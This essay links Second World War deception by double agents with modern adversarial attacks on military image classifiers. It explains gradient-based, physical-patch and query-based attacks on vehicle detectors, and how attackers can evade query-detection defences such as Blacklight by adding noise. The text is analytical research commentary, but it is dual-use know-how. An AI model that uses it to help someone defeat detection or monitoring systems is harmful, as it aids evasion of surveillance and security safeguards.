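In 1941 a British double agent sent the Germans a folder of official-looking papers through the Spanish embassy in London. The papers suggested that air raids on airfields were doing terrible damage. The British hoped to draw the bombers away from towns, which had weaker defences. Masterman (1972), who chaired the committee that decided what the double agents could tell the Germans, recalls in *The Double-Cross System in the War of 1939 to 1945* that nobody could gauge the effect at the time. He wrote the book as a secret report in 1945. That year the British captured German Air Ministry files showing that an officer there had accepted the papers and concluded that airfields were the best target, but by then it was too late to improve the trick.

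By 1944 the Allies had a much faster source in Ultra, the intelligence they got by decrypting German radio messages. They needed it for the Normandy landing that June. To make the Germans expect the main attack farther east, in the Pas de Calais, they invented an army group in south-east England. Radio operators imitated the traffic of its nonexistent divisions, and double agents reported seeing them. FAS's *Fortitude South*, a U.S. Army account of the deception plan, says the German messages that the Allies read through Ultra showed the agents' success.

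The Allies could follow the German reaction almost day by day. On 9 June, three days after the landing, the double agent Garbo told the Germans that 75 Allied divisions had been in Britain on the day of the invasion, when the real number was about fifty. He added that the invented army group had taken no part in the landing, so a second attack must be coming. On the same day the Japanese military attaché in Berlin told Tokyo that the Germans expected this army group to land near Calais and Dunkirk. On 11 June Berlin described Garbo's reports of the past week as "confirmed without exception". Two German armoured divisions moved towards the Pas de Calais, and about seven divisions that the Allies had expected to meet in Normandy stayed in the Pas de Calais for a fortnight.

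A captured German map, reproduced by the Eisenhower Foundation (2025), shows where German intelligence placed the Allied forces on 15 May 1944, including most of the invented ones. Masterman mentions another captured document, a booklet for German field commanders with coloured drawings of the badges of divisions that did not exist. The drawings are hard to explain unless the Germans believed in those divisions, whereas a German division might stay put for many reasons.

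It's less clear why the Germans believed it. Colonel Alexis von Roenne, who headed the German army's intelligence on the Western Allies, reported 89 Allied divisions, which Warfare History Network describes as inflated. The CIA's *Review Bodyguard of Lies* treats him as a case of deception mixed with self-deception. The Allies could learn from a decrypted message that Berlin accepted a number, but not how much Garbo, the false radio traffic or von Roenne had contributed. Masterman thought it pointless to try to divide the credit between the agents and the radio.

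Before the invasion, the British had to work out which agents the Germans trusted. A distrusted agent was dangerous, because the Germans could read his messages in reverse and infer the true target. Masterman's colleagues studied the questions the Germans asked each agent, the remarks they made when they met him and the money they paid him. Masterman calls payment a good but rough test. It could mislead because some officers of the Abwehr, the German military intelligence service, ignored their own suspicions, since a corrupt agent was better for their careers than no agent. An officer could therefore keep paying an agent whose reports the generals ignored. Decrypted messages between headquarters helped the British identify such cases.

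Sometimes the Germans revealed their opinion by accident. In May 1944 an agent called Bronx sent a telegram to Lisbon asking for fifty pounds for her dentist, which in her code meant a landing in the Bay of Biscay. An armoured division stayed near Bordeaux when the real invasion came. In March 1945 the Germans asked her to use a similar dentist code to warn them of the next landing, which suggests they did not think her first warning had been a lie.

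### False reports on the flying bombs

In June 1944 Germany began launching V-1s, small pilotless aircraft packed with explosive, at London. The launch crews set the range before take-off. To correct it, the Germans had to know where the bombs were landing, and they asked their agents in Britain. All of those agents worked for the British, so the Germans were now the ones testing and adjusting, using results their enemy supplied.

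The British saw that most of the bombs were landing two or three miles short of Trafalgar Square. They decided to report mainly those that fell in the north and west of London and to say little about the south and east, so that the Germans would think they were firing too far and shorten the range. More bombs would then fall short of the crowded centre.

A made-up example shows how accurate reports can do this. Suppose five bombs land 6, 4 and 2 km short of the target and 1 and 3 km beyond it. On average they are 1.6 km short. An agent who reports only the last two tells no lies, but the bombs he reports landed an average of 2 km too far. If the Germans shorten the range by 2 km to correct for this, the next bombs will fall an average of 3.6 km short.

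Outright lies were riskier. If a bomb hit St Paul's Cathedral, the news would reach Germany anyway, and an agent who had reported it in Islington would lose all credibility. For the same reason, the government tried to keep the locations out of the public record. Herbert Morrison, the home secretary, told Parliament on 6 July 1944 that he would not publish more about where the bombs fell because it would be useful to the enemy (Hansard, 1944). But London's evening papers later printed maps of the damage.

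The British also had to allow for sources they did not control. A German spy in Portugal, known as Ostro, invented reports from agents in England who did not exist, and the Germans believed the reports. The British plotted his imaginary bombs on a map, worked out their average position, and had their own agents send reports that would move the overall average to where they wanted it. For example, if Ostro reported ten bombs averaging 1 km short and the British wanted the Germans to see an average of 2 km too far, twenty reports from their own agents had to average 3.5 km too far.

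*Doodlebug Summer* (telescoper, 2014) points out that some V-1s also carried radio transmitters, so the Germans could find out where those landed without relying on anyone's reports. R. V. Jones, a physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the British Air Ministry, wrote in *Most Secret War* (1978) that the radio bearings showed the bombs falling short. The Germans trusted their agents instead and decided the radio method was wrong.

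The Cabinet at first rejected the plan. The military chiefs had argued that the bombs had to fall somewhere, and that fewer people would die if they fell where fewer lived, but ministers did not want to be responsible for choosing the area. The agents' controllers got their directive only in mid-August, in grudging terms, about two weeks before the main attack from France ended.

For the V-1, the evidence is against Masterman's belief that the false reports made the Germans shorten their range considerably and helped to save many thousands of lives. Evans and Delaney, in *The V1 (Flying Bomb) attack on London (1944–1945)*, mapped the bombs from British wartime records and found that the average point of impact was 5.6 km south of Tower Bridge, the probable aiming point. An error of that size, less than 4 percent of the distance flown, was normal for the V-1's guidance. German missile officers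 later said they had not changed their aiming points. By Masterman's own account, the bombs were already falling short before the deception began.

The false reports may still have had a smaller effect, by giving the Germans no reason to lengthen the range. The August directive required little more than that. The Germans would have kept the same aim if this deception had succeeded, but also if they had ignored the reports, so the map of impacts can't show whether it worked.

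The evidence that the deception worked is stronger for the V-2, the rocket that followed in September. The Germans could calculate when each rocket would land, so the agents reported real places in central London but paired them with the times of rockets that had landed five to eight miles short. Between 20 January and 17 February 1945, the average point of impact moved east by about two miles a week, until it lay outside London. A captured German map based on the agents' reports put it near Charing Cross, in central London. The Germans evidently believed the false positions, and the impacts shifted in the direction the British wanted. The deception probably caused the shift, though something else could have.

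The Germans mistakenly relied on answers their enemy controlled, and anyone who studies a classifier by sending it test pictures runs the same risk.

### Practitioners on feedback

*Deception Maxims* (1980), a CIA study that tested common beliefs about deception against historical cases, includes the maxim that accurate feedback from the target makes a deception more likely to succeed. Under a rule the study names after Jones, a target becomes harder to deceive as he gets more channels of information, but easier to deceive with each channel the deceiver controls. The British had no control over the V-1's radio transmitters, and were lucky that the Germans distrusted the signals.

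*Toward a General Theory of Deception* (1982), by the American scholar Barton Whaley, lists four ways a trick can fail. The target may not notice it, may think it irrelevant, may misunderstand it, or may see through it. The deceiver may be unable to tell the first three apart, since the enemy does nothing in each case, but they need different remedies. A K site that nobody has noticed must be made more conspicuous, but if bombers ignore it because it has no hangars, the deceiver must add them. Turner could tell which fault his K sites had only because he could compare them with real satellite airfields.

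Most of what anyone knows about feedback comes from deceptions that worked. *Deception Maxims* relied heavily on historical cases that Whaley had collected, and a trick that nobody noticed leaves historians little to find. The people who wrote the accounts also had reasons to prefer successes. Masterman admits that he wanted his report published partly to restore confidence in the secret services, "for it is after all a success story", but he also lists plans that came to nothing. In 1941, for example, the British tried to offer the Germans a new agent in the British censorship office. The Germans didn't pursue the offer, which helped to satisfy the British that Germany was making no real attempt to exploit leaks from the censorship.

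## What does complete knowledge of a model give, and what does it leave unknown?

Turner and Barkas had to guess how a German interpreter would judge a photograph. A deceiver with a complete copy of the enemy's classifier can photograph his own truck from the air, run the picture through the program and read the score, so self-inspection also works against a program. He may have stolen the copy, or the enemy may have used a public model.

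The weights also let the deceiver calculate which change to the picture will lower the classifier's score most, which nobody could do with a human interpreter.

### Following the gradient

The attacker first expresses his goal as a number. To hide a truck, he wants a low "truck" score. He computes the gradient of the score with respect to each pixel, which is nearly the same calculation that training software already does for the weights. He then darkens the pixels where brightening would raise the score and brightens the others. If the score is still too high, he repeats the process on the altered picture.

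The simplest version takes a single step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy published it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method:

new picture = old picture − ε × sign(gradient of the score)

Here ε is the largest change the attacker allows in any pixel, and the sign is +1 or −1. Every pixel changes by the full ε, because even a pixel with a small gradient contributes a little. Zhang and colleagues used this method on small pictures of ten kinds of object. With full knowledge of the model, they cut its accuracy from 73 percent to 8 percent, slightly worse than random guessing.

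A gradient is accurate only for small changes, so a stronger version takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one. If a step moves a pixel more than ε from its original value, the program sets it back to the limit. This method is called projected gradient descent.

A made-up classifier shows how knowing the weights helps an attacker. It multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels by a weight of +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. Brightness runs from 0 to 1, and the attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The gradient of this sum is the list of weights. An attacker who knows them can move each pixel down where its weight is positive and up where it is negative, which lowers the sum by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.02 = 2.0.

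An attacker without the weights must choose the directions at random. About half of his changes raise the sum and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The remainder is typically 0.02, the effect of one pixel (0.0002) times the square root of 10,000, and it is as likely to help the enemy as the attacker. Knowing the weights therefore makes the attack 100 times stronger.

Suppose the program turns the sum into a score between 0 and 1 with the usual formula, 1/(1 + e^−sum). A truck that scored 0.90 would drop to 0.55 after the calculated change but stay at about 0.90 after the random one.

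The advantage grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so it would be 1,000 for a million pixels but only 10 for a hundred. A truck photographed from far above covers few pixels, so the advantage would be small.

### From an image file to a painted roof

Someone who paints a real truck controls the pixels only indirectly, because the way the camera turns paint into pixels depends on distance, angle and light.

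Suppose the attacker paints a pattern of 20 × 20 squares, computed for a drone at a height where each square fills one pixel. Paint can change a pixel by far more than 0.02, so suppose each pixel changes by 0.5. In the made-up classifier, the pattern lowers the sum by 400 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 2.0. If the drone flies twice as high, the pattern covers only 10 × 10 pixels. Each pixel now averages four squares, which partly cancel, and the classifier multiplies it by a weight the attacker did not plan for. The effect shrinks to a random change of about 0.025. Engineers train real detectors to recognise objects at several sizes, so the pattern usually loses less of its effect, but for the same reason.

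The standard remedy is to compute the pattern over many simulated views. At each step the software picks a random distance, angle and brightness, pastes the pattern into a picture with those settings, and computes the gradient. After thousands of steps the pattern lowers the average score over all these views. Athalye and colleagues used this method, called expectation over transformation, to make a 3D-printed turtle that a program classified as a rifle.

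Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, applied it to patches for cars. Their software varied the patch's size, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and changed its brightness and contrast. It also penalised abrupt colour changes and colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Adding simulated rain, snow and fog to the computation made the patches weaker, even on test pictures with simulated weather.

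Altitude also removes fine detail. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera designed a two-metre roof decal as a grid of 256 × 256 squares (*Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, 2026). In an image where each pixel covers 5.6 cm of ground, the decal is only about 36 pixels wide, so each pixel averages roughly seven squares in each direction. They therefore blurred the pattern during the computation so the software would not rely on detail the camera would lose.

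Printing also causes errors. When Shrestha and colleagues printed and scanned a chart of 216 colours, the copies were about 46 percent less vivid than the originals. The choice of colours can matter a great deal. In *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), researchers at Germany's Fraunhofer institute computed patterns that resemble ordinary splinter camouflage and found that repainting them in different colours largely cancelled their effect.

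But an attacker can measure his own printer and restrict the computation to colours it can print. When Shrestha and colleagues did this, the attack became stronger against some models and weaker against others. Distance and angle are harder to account for because the enemy chooses them.

### The Jeep in the desert

RAND, the American research organisation behind the study by Zhang and colleagues, tested such patches in the Californian desert and published the results in 2022. The attacker had full knowledge of three vehicle detectors, including their weights. One was trained on satellite pictures, one on pictures taken from aircraft, and one on drone footage of a Humvee. All three used Faster R-CNN, a detector design from 2015.

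In *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) first pasted the patches into image files and reported two measures of the result. Average precision runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects or ranks false alarms above correct detections. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds. The table shows average precision first and recall second, for the larger of two patch sizes.

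| Detector's training pictures | No patch | Random pattern | Computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 0.05 / 0.12 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.02 / 0.03 |
| Aircraft | 0.45 / 0.62 | 0.27 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.01 |
| Drone footage of a Humvee | 0.71 / 0.77 | 0.71 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.73 |

The digital attack was almost a total success as measured by average precision. The value of knowing the model was clearest with the Humvee detector, because a random pattern of the same size had no effect on its precision. However, the attack hardly reduced that detector's recall. The detector still marked the Humvee but ranked many false alarms above it, which would waste an analyst's time without hiding the vehicle.

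For the field test, a drone followed a Jeep around the property at heights of up to 400 feet, with patches up to four feet square on the Jeep and on the ground along its route. According to Zhang and colleagues, the patches caused the detectors to mark the Jeep as two objects at about 100 feet. Above roughly that height, the effect disappeared.

Hartnett and colleagues judge the same test more harshly. The patches were meant to attract false detections and draw the program away from real objects nearby, but they found no frame in which this worked. The two accounts are compatible, because a program that marks a Jeep twice has made an error but has still detected the Jeep. The patches had not hidden the Jeep below 100 feet either.

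Printing probably did not cause the failure, since close-up phone pictures of the printed patches still produced many false detections. Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale did. They computed one patch on satellite pictures in which each pixel covers 30 cm, so its 160 pixels corresponded to 48 metres of ground, but they printed it 1.2 metres wide, forty times smaller. In a separate digital test, shrinking the patch or the picture to 89.5 percent of its size was enough to cancel the attack. Zhang and colleagues concluded that a working patch might have to be as large as a football field.

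Only one of the patches had been computed over a range of sizes, from half to double, and it did no better. That range is far too narrow to cover a factor of forty. The team also had little computing power, tried only one attack method, and used detectors not tuned for the desert. The test is good evidence that a patch fails when the attacker has the right model but the wrong distance, but much weaker evidence about an attacker who prepares for the drone's flying height.

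### Tests by attackers who knew the height

Du and colleagues had come closer to testing that attacker a year earlier. They filmed cars carrying printed patches from a building at a height of 40 metres and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average score for a car fell by 25 to 80 percent, depending on the car, the light and the position of the patch.

These patches worked at heights where RAND's had failed. Du and colleagues had computed them on photographs taken beforehand of the same street and car park, from the same heights, so they knew where the camera would be as well as the model's weights. The cars, detectors and cameras also differed between the two studies, but the match in height and place is probably the main reason for the better result.

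The result is weaker than it looks, though, because a white car in the sun kept three quarters of its score. A score of 0.9 would have fallen to about 0.67, still above a threshold of 0.5. Part of the effect may also have come from covering the roof at all. On image files of the car park, random patterns lowered the scores by 51 percent and computed ones by 88 percent. The team didn't try random patterns outdoors, so it's unknown how much of the drop there came from the computed pattern itself.

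The best place for the patch also changed outdoors. Strips laid around a car worked better than a roof patch on image files of the street, but worse on the real street. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, reprint these outdoor results and suggest that small placement errors and changes of view disturb a pattern around the car, while a patch on the roof moves with the car.

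Newer attacks work better on image files, but many of their physical tests are more limited than these two. In *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026) repainted whole vehicles in aerial pictures to match their surroundings or a common object nearby, such as a house. This cut the detectors' average precision from about 98 percent to between 11 and 28 percent. Repainting a whole vehicle changes more pixels than adding a patch, and is less conspicuous to a human analyst. But the physical test only used 3D-printed models, with the designs projected onto them and photographed with a phone, and the method doesn't account for changes of viewpoint.

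Shrestha and colleagues tested printed decals on die-cast model vehicles. None hid a vehicle from the program, but the test was so small that the true success rate could be as high as 13 percent. In their simulated aerial pictures, the detector whose weights they knew missed 5.3 percent of vehicles with a computed decal and 3.4 percent with an ordinary decal of the same size, so full knowledge gained them less than two percentage points. They did better against a program that labels every pixel separately, which failed on about 10 to 13 percent of vehicles with computed decals and almost none with ordinary ones.

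*When appearance and motion disagree* (2026) reports a similarly limited result for printable patches on the hulls of uncrewed boats. Patches made with full knowledge of the detector hid the boat in 6 of 33 images for one detector and 8 of 35 for another, and never made it look like a harmless vessel. Severe glare or spray raised the share of missed boats by up to 22 percentage points. The lowest camera angle or the most severe motion blur hid some boats even without a patch.

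Many other tests use distances too short to reveal much about aerial reconnaissance. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) counts 1.5 metres as long range. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) covers every direction around a vehicle and camera angles up to 60 degrees above the horizon, but in a simulator and at 5 to 15 metres. The two outdoor tests from 2021 and 2022 are therefore still useful, though RAND's 100-foot figure comes from one set of patches and one camera and is not a general limit.

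### The estimate of 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues also argued that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from a video camera. They assumed a video rate of 30 frames a second and uncorrelated errors. If the attack succeeded 99 percent of the time, they estimated, the detector would still identify the vehicle once every 3.3 seconds, often enough for a clever program to track it.

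Uncorrelated errors are unlikely, because two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart are almost the same picture. If the patch works in one, it will probably work in the next. Suppose the view changes enough to affect the outcome only once every three seconds, so that each group of 90 frames succeeds or fails together. If the attack still fails in 1 percent of frames, the vehicle is exposed for three seconds about once every five minutes.

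If the drone films a vehicle for one minute and all 1,800 frames are independent, the vehicle's chance of staying hidden throughout is 0.99 to the power of 1,800, or about one in 70 million. If only the twenty three-second blocks are independent, the chance is 0.99 to the power of 20, or 82 percent.

Real footage probably lies between these extremes. Shrestha and colleagues calculate their margins of error by vehicle because repeated views of one parked vehicle are not independent. Du and colleagues found that success depended strongly on the car, which also suggests that failures cluster. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of pedestrian detectors on fixed cameras, measured how long detectors kept missing a person in simulated video. The median run of missed frames was about 11 and the longest about 29, which is under a second at 30 frames a second. If frames were independent and the attack succeeded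 on 99 percent of them, the average run would be about 100 frames, so this attack fell well short of the rate that RAND assumed.

Whether a brief detection matters depends on the tracking program, which links detections from frame to frame. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (2019), a study of self-driving cars, found that an attack on a common setup had to fool the detector in at least 60 consecutive frames to erase an object. A 98 percent success rate was not enough. If success in each frame were independent, that rate would give about a 30 percent chance of 60 successes in a row.

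But trackers also filter out isolated detections, since many of these are false alarms. Suppose a tracker starts to follow an object only after three detections in a row. If the frames are independent and the attack succeeds in 99 percent of them, three consecutive failures will take about nine hours on average. If the failures come in blocks of three seconds, the first block is enough to start a track. Clustering makes exposures rarer, but each one gives the tracker more detections. A different program could link single detections several seconds apart, as Zhang and colleagues had in mind, if there were few false alarms among them, but the example frames from the desert contain many.

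The 3.3-second figure therefore comes from an assumption, not a measurement. RAND's practical conclusion about moving vehicles is still reasonable, because none of the tests on real vehicles came close to hiding them in 99 percent of frames. The argument doesn't apply to a satellite that takes one picture of a parked truck on each pass, where a 99 percent success rate would leave a 1 percent chance of detection per pass.

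### What the weights leave out

A copy of the model can give some hints about the sensor, such as the number of colour channels the program expects and often the image size. It doesn't show when the drone will come, how high or from which side, or whether it carries a second sensor for another band.

The same camera and weights can give a different result if the owner processes the pictures differently before the model receives them. Zhang and colleagues recommend resizing pictures before classification and comparing the answers of several models made for different scales. Resizing pictures by about a tenth cancelled RAND's digital attack, so an attacker would need to know about such a step as well as the weights.

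He therefore still needs the kind of information that Thomson calculated for satellites, which would let him compute a pattern for roughly the right distance and angle. But at 30 cm per pixel, a satellite image shows a truck eight metres long and 2.5 metres wide in only about 220 pixels, so knowing the weights of the made-up classifier would make the attack about 15 times stronger, not 100 times. A low-flying drone would capture the truck in many more pixels, but he can't look up the drone's height and route in advance.

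## Can a deceiver learn a model by testing it?

A deceiver without the weights can still mount a query attack if he can get the classifier's answers to his own pictures. In a score-based attack, he receives the score behind each answer. In a verdict-only attack, also called a hard-label or decision-based attack, he receives only the label.

Suppose, as before, that a net lowers a truck's score from 0.9 to 0.6 and the threshold is 0.5. The score-based attacker can tell that the net helps, but the verdict-only attacker can't, because the answer is "truck" both times. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains that a label usually changes only when the picture is near the decision boundary, which separates pictures that get one label from pictures that get another. A verdict-only attacker therefore has to search close to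 that boundary.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

An attacker who sees scores can measure the gradient instead of calculating it from the weights. He makes one pixel slightly brighter and notes the score, then makes it slightly darker than it was and notes the score again:

gradient for one pixel ≈ (score when brighter by h − score when darker by h) / 2h

This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per input value. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue, so a picture of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values and one gradient requires 301,056 queries. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, calculated that a classifier for pictures of 299 × 299 pixels would require 536,406 queries. Comparing each brighter picture with the original, instead of with a darker one, nearly halves the number of queries but usually gives a less accurate estimate.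 The attacker may also need a new gradient for each of several hundred steps, so *ZOO* updated only a few values at a time.

Single pixels also have very little effect. In the made-up classifier with 10,000 pixels, changing one pixel by 0.02 moves a truck's score of 0.90 by about 0.00002. If the owner rounds the scores to three decimals, the attacker sees no change from altering any single pixel.

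He can do better by changing all the pixels at once in a random pattern. He tests the picture once with the pattern added and once with it subtracted, then compares the two scores. After repeating this with other patterns, he averages them, giving more weight to those that made a bigger difference. In the made-up classifier, a random pattern typically moves the score by about 0.002, which is still visible after rounding. With fifty patterns, or 100 queries, he gets a direction that lowers the sum behind the score by about 0.11. The full gradient would lower it by 2.0 but take 20,000 queries, so he gets nearly 6 percent of the effect with half a percent of the queries. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) uses random patterns in this way.

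Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) used no gradient in *Square Attack*. Their program covers the picture with faint vertical stripes in random colours, then recolours one randomly placed square at a time, keeping the change if it brings the classifier closer to a mistake. On one of the three classifiers they tested, the median attack took a single query, because the random stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the pictures. An attacker who received no answers would have done just as well on those pictures.

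### Following the boundary with verdicts only

Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017), in *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, start with a picture that the classifier mislabels, such as random noise. They move it in small random steps towards a picture that the classifier labels correctly, and undo any step that produces the correct label. The result looks almost exactly like the second picture, but the classifier still mislabels it.

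This method wastes the answers to the steps that fail. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) uses those answers too. At the boundary, it tries many small random changes, notes the label each one gets, and averages the results to estimate the direction of the gradient. It then steps in that direction and returns to the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, reduced the number of queries mainly by starting from a better guess. Classifiers tend to be more sensitive to some mixtures of coarse and fine detail than to others, so the attack begins with a pattern that has one of these mixtures and is derived from the picture. It then tests the effect of switching whole patches of the pattern from brighter to darker.

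An attacker using an adversarial patch has to choose its position and size as well as its pattern. In *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection*, MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2026) search for all three using the detector's scores, and enlarge the patch only when progress stalls. They count a patch as successful when the score for the original label falls by at least 0.25, to 0.10 or less. The patches succeeded on 59 to 90 percent of pictures, depending on the detector.

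| Attack | Answer received | Goal | Queries per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brendel and colleagues, 2017 | Label | Any wrong label, with the smallest possible change | 1.2 million (average) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Score | A chosen wrong label | 11,550 (median) |
| Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 | Label | A chosen wrong label | 2.7 million (median) |
| Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2019 | Score | Any wrong label | 31 to 197 (averages for three classifiers) |
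| Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019 | Label | Any wrong label | About 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2026 | Label | Any wrong label | 36 (median) |
| MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2026 | Score | Suppressing the original label with a patch | 177 to 1,079 (medians for three detectors) |

The number of queries needed has fallen a great deal, but part of the drop comes from differences in the attackers' goals. Getting a chosen wrong label is much harder than getting any wrong label. Someone hiding a truck can accept any label that isn't a vehicle, while someone who wants a shed to pass for a tank needs a particular one. Brendel and colleagues also needed far fewer queries when they settled for a change too faint to notice instead of seeking the smallest possible one.

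Attacks on commercial services show a similar fall in the number of queries. *Making targeted black-box evasion attacks effective and efficient* (2019) estimates that Ilyas and colleagues spent about 20,000 queries on one picture to get a chosen label from Google's online image-labelling service. Liu and colleagues needed about 20 to get any wrong label from the same service. An attacker with substitute models may need even fewer. In *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022), an attack using 20 substitutes changed Google's top label for 91 percent of pictures, with an average of 2.9 queries.

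When Liu and colleagues allowed up to 1,000 queries, their attacks succeeded on 97.5 percent of pictures, and the median of 36 is for those successful attacks. With a limit of 50 queries, they succeeded on 55 percent. Against a classifier whose training included adversarial examples, they succeeded on only about half the pictures within 1,000 queries.

All these figures are for changes to a single image file, but the paint on a truck has to work in many pictures. When MohajerAnsari and colleagues included random changes of view in their search, the median for one detector rose from 1,079 queries to 1,582. They report that an earlier method, which searched for one patch to work across many pictures, used about 110,000 queries.

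### Querying with a real truck

To query an enemy's classifier on a battlefield, the deceiver has to paint a truck, park it where a drone will pass, and wait to see whether the enemy shells it. At best, he gets one unreliable yes or no. The enemy may fire because a scout on the ground reported the truck, or may not fire because an analyst rejected a correct detection, shells are scarce, or cloud hid the truck.

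Suppose this answer is right 70 percent of the time. If the deceiver repeats each test 15 times and goes with the majority, he will be right 95 percent of the time, which is the chance that at least 8 of the 15 answers are correct. A search that takes 1,000 queries in the laboratory would then take 15,000 exposures. At ten a day, it would last more than four years.

The factor of 15 depends on the method. HopSkipJump averages many verdicts in one part of its search, where about six times as many exposures would make up for the errors. Errors do more harm when the deceiver finds the boundary by halving the distance, because one wrong answer sends the search to the wrong side. Even if each answer were 95 percent reliable, about 50 in 1,000 would be wrong. To be 95 percent sure that all 1,000 were right, the deceiver would have to repeat each test nearly 90 times. Chen, Jordan and Wainwright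 found that their attack became unstable against a defence that made the answers near the boundary uncertain.

A majority vote also helps only if the errors are independent. If the enemy has no shells for a week, all 15 trucks survive no matter how they are painted. The deceiver can partly correct for this by parking an undisguised truck nearby, much as Turner compared his decoy airfields with real ones. If the undisguised truck survives too, he learns little from the survival of the painted one.

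Searching pixel by pixel with a real truck is unrealistic, even with the best current method. Liu and colleagues' 36 queries would become a feasible-sounding 540 exposures, but each query depends on changing pixels exactly, each by at most 5 percent of the brightness range. Dust, sunlight and the drone's angle would alter the picture more than that between exposures.

### Comparing a few disguises

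Instead of searching pixel by pixel, the deceiver can prepare 16 paint schemes and find out which of them the enemy misses. Testing each scheme 15 times takes 240 exposures, or 24 days at ten a day. Testing an undisguised truck for comparison brings the total to 255.

The chance that all 16 verdicts will be right is only 44 percent (0.95 to the power of 16). But the deceiver can retest the few schemes that seem to work, which adds perhaps 50 exposures. An army could manage this, especially if it ran the tests with trucks it had to park in view of the enemy anyway.

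The deceiver's gain depends on the schemes he starts with. Suppose he tests 16 schemes, each a 20 × 20 pattern like the one computed for the made-up classifier, but with its squares chosen at random. The best of them would lower the sum by about 0.18, compared with 2.0 for the computed pattern. The truck's score would fall only from 0.90 to 0.88, so the random patterns are hardly worth testing. The method works if the candidates already differ greatly in their effect, as a net, a tarpaulin and a false roof might, or if the deceiver has computed them on a substitute model.

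Small differences between schemes would also take many more exposures to detect. The same comparison is easy in a laboratory. *Robust Assessment of Real-World Adversarial Examples* (2019) measured how often a program detected an object in 500 video frames with and without a printed patch. A plain white patch lowered the detection rate by 24 percentage points on average, so a deceiver should also compare his patterns with a plain white sheet.

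### A working unit on a bench

The battlefield calculation doesn't apply to a deceiver who has a working copy of the enemy's equipment, either captured or bought from the same exporter. He can query it on a bench as often as he likes and be sure of the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues wrote in 2017 that a large classifier took tens of milliseconds per picture on a graphics processor. At 30 milliseconds each, 301,056 queries take two and a half hours, and 1,079 take about half a minute.

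The unit has to run outside its drone, accept pictures, and display some kind of answer. If it only draws a box around each vehicle on an operator's screen, the deceiver is limited to a verdict-only attack, which is practical on a bench. He can also hold printed patterns in front of the unit's camera, which tests the sensor and the classifier together. He still has to simulate the drone's height and angle, and the results apply only if the units at the front use the same version of the model.

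In *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, a study from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, Smith and Ingram (2025) warn that academic attacks often ignore operational conditions and may fail in the real world. Like Zhang and colleagues, they add that someone who has broken into a system has better options than computing adversarial inputs. This is a good objection to query attacks on a network, but it is weaker for a captured unit, because tampering with that unit doesn't affect the ones the enemy still has. A pattern that fools the captured unit may also fool the others.

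### Detecting and misleading the tester

The owner of an online service can limit the number of queries, but this no longer gives much protection. In 2019 Google's service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, according to Chen, Jordan and Wainwright. At that rate, even 301,056 queries would take less than three hours, and 20 would take under a second.

The defender can also look for attacks in the record of past queries, since an attacker usually sends many nearly identical pictures. Blacklight, a detection program, reduces each picture to a set of short codes and raises an alarm when a new picture shares many of them with earlier ones. Some other detectors check each account separately, so an attacker can avoid them by using several accounts.

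Surveillance cameras also produce many nearly identical pictures, which can cause false alarms. Lee, Fang and Chang (2026), in *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, therefore check the scores as well. Each query in an attack depends on earlier answers, so the scores are related over time, while Lee and colleagues expect the scores of ordinary frames to be independent. Their method detected up to 100 percent of attacks with a false-alarm rate of at most 6 percent, compared with 42 percent for an existing detector. But their expectation is doubtful for a drone, because a truck's score would probably rise steadily as the drone approached. At a rate of 6 percent, a system that checked 1,000 harmless sequences a day would also still raise 60 false alarms.

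Attackers can adapt too. When Liu and colleagues added random noise to their queries, Blacklight's detection rate fell from about 77 percent to zero. The attack still fooled the classifier on 43 percent of pictures within 100 queries.

Another defence is to add random noise to the scores. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2021) explains that score-based attacks depend on the difference between two scores. Suppose the owner of the made-up classifier adds noise of about 0.01 to every score. A truck at 0.90 remains well above a threshold of 0.5, but the attacker has to repeat each comparison about sixty times to be reasonably sure whether a random pattern helped. The noise does little against a verdict-only attack except close to the boundary, where it can change the label.

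An army has no accounts to block, but its analysts could search the drone's pictures for similar trucks that keep appearing in different paint. They would have a fair chance of noticing 15,000 exposures, but they might mistake 240 spread along a front over several weeks for ordinary traffic.

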